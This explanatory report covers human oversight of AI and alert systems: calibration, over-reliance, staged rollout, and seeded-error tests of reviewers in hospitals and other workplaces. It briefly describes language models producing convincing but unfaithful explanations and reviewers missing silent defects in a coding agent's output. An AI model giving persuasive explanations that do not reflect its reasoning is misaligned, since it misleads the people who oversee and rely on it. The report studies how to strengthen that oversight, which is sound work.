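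Without a check, many participants showed a cry-wolf effect. Of the 35 for whom half or fewer of the alerts were true, 16 ignored more than nine alerts in ten. Ignoring alerts made financial sense in the experiment because a missed fault cost no more than a needless repair. At a PPV of 10 percent, someone who ignored every alert would be right 90 percent of the time but would miss every fault the detector had found.

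When participants in the second experiment could open an image that always revealed whether the container was faulty, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored more than 90 percent of alerts, and these participants kept checking even though most alerts turned out to be false. They also made better decisions about alerts than participants with a more accurate system. At a PPV of 10 percent, 98 percent of decisions were correct, compared with 82 percent at a PPV of 70 percent. Participants who received mostly true alerts more often acted without opening the image.

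Checking took time from the participants' other task, ordering chemicals. Those whose alerts had PPVs of 50 percent or less placed 19 percent fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment. In the group with the lowest PPV, 100 containers would produce about 42 alerts, four of them true. At eight seconds each, checking them all would take more than five and a half minutes of a block that lasted about 13 minutes.

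Making the check longer did little harm, but adding a third task brought back the cry-wolf effect at the lowest PPV, where three of the 12 participants ignored more than 90 percent of alerts. At a PPV of 30 percent, people still checked most alerts. The third task also made people rely more on the absence of an alert. When 7 percent of the containers without an alert were faulty, participants in the second experiment checked about 40 percent of these containers, but those with the third task checked only about 9 percent.

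Hospitals can't expect an effect as large as in the second experiment. The check there was infallible, whereas a heart trace takes skill to read and may remain ambiguous. Participants could also act on an alert with a few clicks, and they used the system for less than an hour or so. Still, the results suggest that putting the patient's live trace in the message would be an easy improvement for the nurse in the corridor. They also suggest removing low-value alerts first, because a nurse with too many other tasks may not open the trace.

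### Why a check can do more than a reason

Extra information helps a person judge an alert only if it tends to differ between true alerts and false ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

Odds that the alert is true, after the information = odds before × (chance of seeing the information if the alert is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the alert is false)

At the looser threshold in the earlier worked example, 14 percent of alerts were true. If the system attaches an equally plausible reason to every alert, true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that an alert is true stays at 14 percent. The nurse may feel better informed, but she has no better grounds for acting. If she instead has a quick test that comes out positive for 90 percent of true alerts and 10 percent of false ones, a positive result raises the probability to 59 percent and a negative one lowers it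 to about 2 percent.

The reason a system gives for an alert can direct a clinician to the right check. "Heart rate 118" is useful if she can look at the trace and see that a sensor has slipped. Engineers should link each reason to the evidence for it and, where possible, include evidence the detector did not use, because a graph of a faulty sensor's readings may just repeat the error. A second sensor or a look at the patient can expose it.

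### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display shows the probability that an output is right. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often such outputs are right. For example, about 70 percent of the alerts marked 70 percent should be true. A calibrated probability on an alert is in effect the positive predictive value (PPV) of alerts at that level of confidence.

To check calibration, engineers can group past alerts by the probability displayed and count how many were true. These figures are for an imaginary system with 1,000 alerts:

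| Displayed probability | Alerts | True alerts expected | True alerts found | Share found true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 45 | 9% |
| 30% | 250 | 75 | 70 | 28% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 42 | 35% |
| 70% | 80 | 56 | 36 | 45% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 27 | 54% |

The system is well calibrated at low probabilities and overconfident at high ones, where staff are most likely to act without checking. Chance doesn't explain the gap in the last row, because with 27 true alerts out of 50, the real share probably lies between 40 and 68 percent, well below 90. The simplest fix is to display the share of alerts found true instead of the system's figure, and then repeat the count on new cases. The engineers should also make a separate table for each important group of patients, because in a combined table overconfidence in one group can cancel out underconfidence in another.

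Calibration alone doesn't make a display useful. Since 220 of the 1,000 alerts were true, a system that marked every alert "22 percent" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A buyer also needs to see the AUROC, which measures how well a system ranks cases, but the AUROC isn't enough by itself either, because it would stay the same if every displayed probability were halved.

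Like the PPV, calibration depends on the base rate. If sepsis is half as common in a new hospital and the patients are otherwise similar, the actual odds of sepsis at each displayed probability roughly halve, so an alert marked 50 percent would be correct about a third of the time.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A system can do harm by overstating or understating its confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024) reports experiments in which overconfident AI led people to rely on its advice too much, and underconfident AI led them to rely on it too little. Both errors reduced how much the advice improved people's accuracy, by about the same amount. Staff who already distrust automation may find underconfidence harder to notice, since it confirms what they expect.

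A model's confidence is especially likely to mislead when a case is unlike anything in the training data. A model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs will label a squirrel as one or the other, often with high confidence. A sepsis model trained on adults will still produce a score for a child. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar cases that lowers the displayed confidence or passes the case to a person.

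*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond to such flags. In each round, 130 online participants had 18 seconds to correct a model's labels on 15 animal pictures. A green border meant model confidence of at least 80 percent, and a yellow one meant less. Every round had five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. Half of the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, which the model should have recognised, and the other half saw errors on animals outside its training.

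People in the second group said they understood the model better, and they responded faster, but they corrected fewer errors. The flags were equally accurate in both groups, so a feeling of understanding is a poor test of a display. It is better to measure what people accept and correct, and this measure will matter again when staff start using the system. Harris and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people performed worst with a model that was often wrong but showed high confidence.

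### When explanations reduce over-reliance

In research published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. They studied tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) recount in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Designers often add explanations hoping people will notice bad reasoning and reject the advice, but this research gave little support for that.

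In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see the advice or its explanation, for example by imposing a wait. It reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but also of correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, and forcing leads people to reject an additional 10 percent of the wrong ones and 3 percent of the correct ones. They would catch 20 more errors and reject 24 more good recommendations. This could be worthwhile if an error can kill a patient and a needless rejection wastes only a minute. It would not be worthwhile for routine advice, and people who already resent the system's interruptions may find a way around the wait. Forcing is best kept for a few decisions with serious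 consequences.

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people often over-rely on AI because they choose to save effort. A person can accept the advice, check it, or do the task alone, and will tend to accept it if checking is as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted. If the answer was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

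The highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, where solving was slow but spotting a broken wall was easier, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route. Routes that were easier to follow helped more than directions in words, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

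These mazes suited explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error, but workplace software often gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Still, an explanation is likely to help when checking it takes less effort than doing the task and can reveal a mistake.

| Output | Checking with the explanation | Doing the task alone | Likely to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reduce the dose because of poor kidney function" | Open the linked laboratory result | Find the result and the dosing rule | Yes |
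| "The patient had a stroke in 2019", from a long record | Read the linked passage | Search the record | Yes |
| "The record mentions no allergies" | Nothing to link to | Search the record | No |
| "This applicant has good judgement" | Read the application | Read the application | No |

When a system reports that something is missing from a set of documents, it can't show a passage as evidence, so a reviewer has to repeat the search or accept the claim. It would help to list the documents the system searched, and to run an ordinary text search for the relevant terms as a second check.

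### Reasons written by language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects people. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with help from a model's prepared responses, half of which gave the wrong answer. The responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

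| What participants saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The main finding from 2021 held up: explanations increased agreement with correct and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones. (People who saw only an answer agreed more often when it was wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

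The best combination of explanation and sources depends on the reviewer's job. If the model were right nine times in ten and people behaved as they did in this study, they would be right 74 percent of the time with both and 69 percent with sources alone. But they would reject 32 percent of wrong answers with sources alone and 23 percent with both. If the reviewer's job is to catch errors, the interface should show the sources first and keep the explanation behind a click. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest placing sources above explanations.

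Even with sources, participants accepted most of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Opening them also roughly doubled the time per question, to about two minutes, which staff on a busy ward may not have. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim.

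People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70 percent) than when it was consistent (83 percent). Software could highlight such contradictions, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained any, so a consistent explanation is little evidence that the answer is right.

Another problem is that a language model generates its explanation as more text, and nothing ensures that this text describes the computation behind the answer. An explanation that does describe it is called faithful. In the maze experiments, the highlighted route led to the exit the AI had chosen, so a wrong choice left a visible fault in the route. A language model's explanation is not tied to its answer in this way. Kim and colleagues do not claim that the explanations they studied were faithful, and note that even developers find this extremely hard to judge.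 They also suggest that models explain so readily because people prefer detailed responses and developers train models on those preferences. Such training can reward a convincing explanation even when it is not faithful.

Suppose a model advises stopping a drug and cites poor kidney function, but would have given the same advice for any patient on that ward because doctors there often stopped the drug in its training data. If the laboratory result is real and serious enough, the doctor can properly act on it, whatever the model based its advice on. The unfaithful reason causes harm later, when the model gives the same advice for a patient with healthy kidneys, or when the hospital introduces it on another ward and expects its advice to depend on kidney function.

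Engineers can test whether a stated reason affected the advice by changing the cited fact and running the case again. If the advice stays the same when the kidney result is normal, the system did not need that reason to give it, although another good reason may have been enough. Engineers should repeat each run several times, because a language model's output can vary by chance, and test many cases, changing both the kidney result and the ward. Until a model passes, its interface should label the reasons "Evidence to check in the record" rather than "Why the system recommended this".

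## Introducing a system so that trust matches its accuracy

Staff form an opinion of a new system before they have used it, and a few bad days at the start can settle that opinion for months. The people introducing it should aim for appropriate reliance, meaning that staff follow the system's advice when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Raising trust is a different aim, and it is harmful if the system doesn't deserve that trust.

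### How trust forms and changes

People judge a new system partly by the ones they already know. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people use several machines at once. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes an experiment for the US Air Force in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly, and the students could accept a label or first look at a photograph. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one drone was right only 70 percent of the time.

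Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally, even when one was faulty. Others learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every answer. They appropriately trusted the faulty drone less, but its errors also led them to trust the three perfect drones less, and check them more, than students whose drones were all perfect did. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the detailed results.

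Bad drug alerts could likewise reduce trust in a good sepsis model used alongside them. But the four drones did identical work, and Shaw suggests that people may find it easier to judge each machine separately when the machines differ. A hospital can help by removing its worst old alerts before it introduces the new system.

Chance also gives some users a bad first impression. If a system is right 90 percent of the time, about 7 percent of users will see three or more errors in their first ten cases. To a user who sees exactly three, the system looks 70 percent accurate. Even if that user weighs every case equally and the system then performs as usual, the accuracy they have observed will take about 30 more cases to reach 85 percent. If they check only one output in five, it will take about 150 cases. A user who stops checking altogether cannot find out that the system is usually right.

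An error on an easy case probably reduces trust more than an error on a hard one, because the user can see the mistake at once. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert for a healthy patient waiting to go home may conclude that the system can't handle difficult patients either. That conclusion would be fair about a colleague but is less reliable for a model, which may fail on cases that people find easy and do well on ones they find hard. Engineers should look for easy-case errors before launch and fix them first, even if there are few.

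De Visser and colleagues cite their own earlier research in which people came to trust a robot more over time even though it made many mistakes. They propose lowering expectations when people trust a system too much and repairing trust when people trust it too little. On a hospital ward, repair could mean telling staff within a day why the system was wrong and what the engineers have changed. An apology without a fix might also raise trust, but it wouldn't make the system more accurate.

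### Losing confidence after seeing a model err

The best-known evidence on early errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, people read application data from business school students and predicted each student's performance as a percentile among classmates. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus, which was one dollar for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither.

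The model was more accurate than people in every experiment, yet participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. Even those who had watched it beat the human forecaster chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model in all four, while seeing a person perform lowered confidence in the person in only one, although people made larger errors.

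Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Part of it looks reasonable, because the business school model was poor in absolute terms, and anyone who expected an expert system had good reason to be disappointed. The average bonuses imply that the model's forecasts came within five percentiles of the actual result only about 18 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the participants' forecasts. But the pattern also held when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where the model's average error was about four ranks and the participants' was more than eight.

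Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, though the two results come from separate experiments. Staff whose judgement the system might replace could therefore be harder to persuade than their managers.

One remedy is to give people some control over the system's output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A prescribing system could let doctors adjust a recommended dose within a narrow range without giving a reason. The adjustments may make some doses worse, so this is worthwhile mainly where doctors would otherwise ignore the recommendation.

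People can also trust poor aids too much. *Researchers creating improved interfaces to help machines and humans work together* (Delaughter, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants memorised images and then picked them out from similar ones with the help of an automated aid. They trusted highly reliable aids too little and highly unreliable ones too much, but came closer to the right level with experience. Some of this error is reasonable, since after a handful of cases the safest guess about any aid is that it's neither superb nor useless. Feedback should bring trust closer to the aid's accuracy, but only if people see enough cases.

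After seeing the model perform, Dietvorst's participants were about equally confident in the model and in the human forecaster, but most of them still bet on the human. Asking them how much they trusted the model would not have predicted that choice.

### Measuring what people do

Suppose an AI system advises on 200 cases and is right in 160. Reviewers follow it in 150 of those 160 cases and in 30 of the 40 where it is wrong. When they reject a wrong output, their own answer is always right.

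| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers followed it | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Reviewers departed from it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Final decision correct | 150 | 10 | 160 |

The reviewers agree with the system 90 percent of the time, and the final decisions are 80 percent accurate. The system would have been just as accurate without review, because the reviewers corrected ten errors and introduced ten of their own.

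Neither the agreement rate nor the final accuracy reveals why. Two other rates do:

- Reviewers followed the system in 94 percent of the cases where it was right (150 of 160).
- They departed from it in 25 percent of the cases where it was wrong (10 of 40).

The reviewers could tell good outputs from bad ones better than chance, but not well enough to improve on the system. If they had departed from one output in ten at random, they would have corrected four errors and spoiled 16 good answers, for a final accuracy of 74 percent.

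How well they need to tell them apart depends on how accurate the system is:

Final accuracy = (AI accuracy × share of right outputs followed) + (AI error rate × share of wrong outputs departed from × chance that the correction is right)

If every correction is right, review improves on the system only when:

Departure rate when AI is wrong ÷ departure rate when AI is right > AI accuracy ÷ AI error rate

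At 80 percent accuracy the right-hand side is 4, the same as the reviewers' ratio (25 percent divided by 6.25 percent). At 95 percent accuracy the right-hand side is 19. If the hospital installed a system that accurate and the reviewers kept the same habits, they would lower its accuracy from 95 to about 90 percent. An upgrade can therefore make a previously harmless review harmful.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. As with alert thresholds, the organisation should estimate how much harm each kind of error does before deciding what rates it will accept. The reviewers in the example may be worth having if a missed error does more harm than a needless departure.

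To measure the two rates, someone has to establish the right answer for each case, from the outcome or from expert judgement. On a sample of cases, the software should also have reviewers enter their own answer before it shows the system's. This measures how accurate reviewers are on their own, and it distinguishes those who already agreed with the system from those who changed their minds.

Reviewers should have a way to record that they are unsure, because AI advice can make people less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

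Measuring how often reviewers depart from wrong outputs takes many cases. If they depart from 10 of 40 wrong outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 40 percent. A system that is right 95 percent of the time needs about 800 cases to produce 40 errors, so an organisation will usually have to pool results across reviewers.

### When people and AI do worse together

Many studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't, but that comparison isn't enough. In the 200-case example, if the reviewers would have been 70 percent accurate on their own, the system raised their accuracy by ten points, but they were still no more accurate than the system alone.

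Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

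The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the studies, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
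| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. This would explain the results in the table, but it remains a hypothesis.

The losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do with most alerts and approvals. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference on average, though some designs may have helped and others done harm.

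Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of the result at any one hospital. The experiments also predate most current language models, and most tested only one arrangement, in which a person decides after seeing the AI's answer. Three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of the task had a positive average result, but this too is too uncertain to rely on. The meta-analysis is a good reason to measure all three accuracies locally, but it only weakly supports removing the reviewer.

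Professional expertise doesn't guarantee a gain from AI assistance either. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran an experiment with professional radiologists for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working paper that first appeared in 2023. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but giving them case information that the AI lacked did.

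In combining the evidence, the radiologists made the errors of giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves. To see why the second error matters, suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. Her reading of the X-ray raises the odds to 4 to 1, and the AI's reading alone would do the same. If the two readings were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. But if both rest on the same shadow, the second reading adds little and the correct probability is close to 80 percent.

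Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless doctors can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. In a 2025 editorial, team member Pranav Rajpurkar and physician-scientist Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in the announcement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

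Separating the roles makes sorting the cases the difficult part. The sorting rule must recognise the cases that the AI will get wrong, and nobody will check the ones it assigns to the AI by mistake. A hospital would need to test that rule as carefully as it tests the model. The law may still require a person to review the result.

### Cognitive surrender

The radiologists relied too little on AI, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a preprint from the Wharton School, found people relying on it too much. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from deliberately handing over a task, as one does with a calculator.

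Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71 percent when the chatbot was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong.

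Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. They then followed its advice 93 percent of the time when it was right and 80 percent when it was wrong. They therefore rejected 7 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones, a ratio of less than 3. At those rates, with a chatbot that was right four times in five, they would have done slightly worse than the chatbot alone. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

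The 80 percent figure overstates how far the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answer was the one people are most tempted to give, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm. "Surrender" may also be too harsh a word for someone who solves fewer than half of such puzzles and has usually found chatbots to be right. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, participants averaged about 51 percent, five points more than people without one.

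In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92 percent compared with 88). Cognitive forcing did worse because it made people reject good advice as well. But participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, it's unclear which one worked. In a hospital, feedback would also arrive days later and be less certain.

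In these experiments, people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed wrong advice more often, but in the complacency experiment described earlier, high scorers caught more failures. A questionnaire may help explain the two rates, but it can't replace measuring them.

Shaw and Nave's participants had no particular skill at the puzzles, while the radiologists had years of training and a reading of their own to defend. A workplace may have both novices and experts. If its managers respond to a low average reliance rate by urging everyone to trust the system more, they could mainly persuade the newest staff, who may already rely on it too much.

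### Training operators as well as improving the system

In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two serving US officers and a researcher, argue that organisations spend too much of their effort on the machine. They note that work on trustworthy AI concentrates on matters such as explainability and pays little attention to the operator. Their model is military aviation, where aircrew train all year and are continuously evaluated, just as engineers monitor the aircraft before and during flight.

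Christianson and colleagues want operators to learn what the AI can and can't do, and how their own behaviour drifts. Drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. An operator who knows about this tendency may notice it in time. They also recommend monitoring the performance of both the operators and the AI, and introducing AI in phases.

They do not test their argument in the article, but experiments give it some support. De Visser and colleagues report that drone supervisors checked the system's recommendations most appropriately when they had both feedback and training on realistic scenarios.

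Training has limits, however. In the drone experiment, telling students each drone's exact accuracy brought their trust ratings closer to the truth but helped their performance less. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. The columnist argues more broadly that many people trust machines even after a warning. Airline pilots do better partly because they learn how each mode of the automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills. Few nurses or software developers get comparable practice.

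Training also can't repair a bad design. Christianson and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to force them into repeated dives. Boeing had used that software to make the aircraft handle like an older model, which spared airlines extensive retraining. Better-trained pilots might have coped, but the software should not have depended on that. An organisation that responds to every missed error with more training should check whether reviewers had the time and information to catch the error.

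### A staged introduction

A staged introduction limits how many people see the system's worst errors. The case for it is mostly practical, since the team can find problems at each stage while they are still easy to fix. The team should set the standard for passing each stage before the first one begins, when nobody has a reason to lower it.

| Stage | What happens | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
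| 1. Silent trial | The system runs on live data without showing its output to the people who will use it | Output arrives in time to act on, the data feed has no serious gaps, and the number of alerts per shift fits the limit |
| 2. Comparison with local cases | Experts judge a sample of outputs, and staff judge the same cases without the AI | The system reaches the agreed sensitivity and PPV, overall and in each important group |
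| 3. Small group | About ten people use the system, and a second person checks their decisions | Final decisions are more accurate than those of staff alone and of the AI alone |
| 4. Practice on real failures | Every future user works through past cases that include the system's errors | As a group, users depart from at least half of the wrong outputs and follow at least 95 percent of the right ones |
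| 5. Feedback on outcomes | The small group regularly learns which of its decisions were right | Both rates hold steady or improve for two months |
| 6. Wider use | Departments start one at a time | Each department repeats the measurements before the next one starts |

The silent trial has to last long enough to include enough events to measure sensitivity. If 2 percent of cases are events, 5,000 cases will contain about 100, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80 percent to within about 8 percentage points. Because nobody acts on the output, an alert can't prompt the diagnosis that is then used to count it as correct. The team should decide beforehand what to do if the system appears to have found a patient in danger whom everyone else has missed. One option is to have a clinician outside the ward review the highest scores each day, though the trial would then no longer be fully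 silent.

The second stage shows whether the system and the staff should work on the same cases. If the system is much more accurate than the staff on one type of case, and staff can't tell when it is wrong, the evidence from Vaccaro and Agarwal suggests that staff review will make those decisions worse. The team could have staff review only the cases where they have information that the system lacks.

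The small group should include some sceptics, because volunteers tend to be people who already like the technology. Before the group starts, the team should tell its members how often the system was right on local cases and where it failed. The team might say, "It was right in 160 of 200 cases here. Half of its errors were in patients on the day after surgery." Someone who expects one error in five is less likely to give up on the system after the first error. If several types of output are ready, the group should begin with the one whose errors do the least harm.

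The practice cases come from errors found in the first three stages, so they are more convincing than invented ones. They should include easy cases that the system got wrong and wrong outputs that came with persuasive reasons. The pass mark in the table suits a system that is 80 percent accurate. Users who just meet it would raise final accuracy to 86 percent if all their corrections were right. The mark would be too low for a system that is 95 percent accurate, because users would need to reject fewer than 3 percent of its right outputs while still catching half of the wrong ones.

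A practice score is only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. If someone catches 10 of 20 errors, their true rate could be anywhere between 30 and 70 percent, so managers should use the score to offer more practice, not to rank staff. Practice scores also overstate how well people catch errors in real work, because people in practice know that errors are coming. Placing known errors in the live queue gives a harder test.

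Feedback should cover alerts that people dismissed as well as those they acted on. Otherwise, a nurse who dismisses a true alert may never learn that the patient later developed sepsis, so the correct alert won't increase the nurse's trust in the system. A short weekly list of cases where the user and the system disagreed, with the outcome of each, would be enough.

As more departments start using the system, those still waiting serve as a comparison, and choosing their order at random makes that comparison fairer. A new version of the model should go through the silent trial again, however well the old one did, because staff will trust it as much as they learned to trust the old one, and it may fail on different cases.

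## Testing whether human review catches errors

A small group of reviewers may catch errors well during a staged introduction, when the queue is short and their work is closely watched. To learn whether they still do so a year later, the organisation has to test them on live work. The most direct way is to place known errors among the ordinary cases and count how many they catch.

### What approvals and sign-offs leave out

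As with the recommended doses described earlier, a high approval rate may mean that the outputs are good or that nobody is reading them. A signature identifies who approved the output, which may matter for liability, but people can sign without reading. Time on screen is slightly more useful because it can expose approvals that were too fast for the reviewer to have read the output, such as two seconds for a three-page letter. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, since a case may stay open for four minutes while they are on the phone.

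Even people who make an effort can miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a coding agent as it wrote Python functions. Some of the code had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail. Other code passed the tests but had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement or caused a failure on an unusual input. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They moved on once the tests passed and they were satisfied, so a log could look the same for good code and for code with a silent defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people, apparently the same experiment, in which participants missed silent defects but felt confident. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault.

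How often reviewers make changes is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. To test an AI system that rates teaching videos, *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts a mix of correct ratings and planted wrong ones. The experts detected 29 percent of the planted errors that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. But they revised their own ratings in 21 percent of the cases with a planted error and in 17 percent of those with a correct AI rating.

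### Measuring what reviewers stop

The two reliance rates used when introducing a system can also measure ongoing review, as the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop) and the false reversal rate (the share of correct outputs that they reverse). A wrong output counts as stopped only if the reviewer prevents it from taking effect, so one that goes through with the comment "looks odd" is a miss.

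Suppose an AI system handles 500 cases a day and gets 10 of them wrong. If reviewers catch 75 percent of the errors and wrongly reverse 3 percent of the correct outputs, they stop seven or eight errors a day and reverse about 15 correct outputs. Even ignoring staff time, this review is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about twice as much harm as a needless reversal.

An organisation can't calculate the catch rate from daily work alone because it doesn't know how many outputs are wrong. The errors that come to light later are a poor substitute for the total, since others stay hidden. The organisation can instead place a known number of errors in the queue, called seeded errors, and count how many reviewers catch. To estimate the false reversal rate, experts can judge a random sample of the outputs that reviewers reversed.

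### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which vision researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that an image contained none. In a 2007 repeat with realistic baggage X-rays, people missed 46 percent of rare targets.

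Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, mammographers missed 30 percent of cancers in their clinical work but 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Real screening is an extreme case of low prevalence, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

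People are also more likely to miss a particular type of target when that type is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer might therefore catch an AI system's common errors but miss an error it makes once a year.

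People miss rare targets for several reasons. They look at fewer objects when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. Haste also causes misses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last response. A button that reopens the previous case is therefore an easy improvement, though it's unlikely to help a reviewer who never saw the error.

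### Better systems, rarer errors

A more accurate AI makes errors rarer, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them, which is known as the prevalence effect. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 80 percent, missing 20. An upgrade then reduces the errors to 10. Reviewers would miss two if their catch rate stayed at 80 percent, but five if it fell to 50 percent. Five is still far fewer than 20, so the prevalence effect is not a reason to reject the upgrade. But an organisation that assumed the old catch rate would expect two missed errors instead of five.

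Reviewers can catch a smaller share without being careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. The model assumes that the chance of still not having found an error falls exponentially with time. The best checking time is then:

Checking time = κ × ln(error rate ÷ break-even rate)

Break-even rate = κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one)

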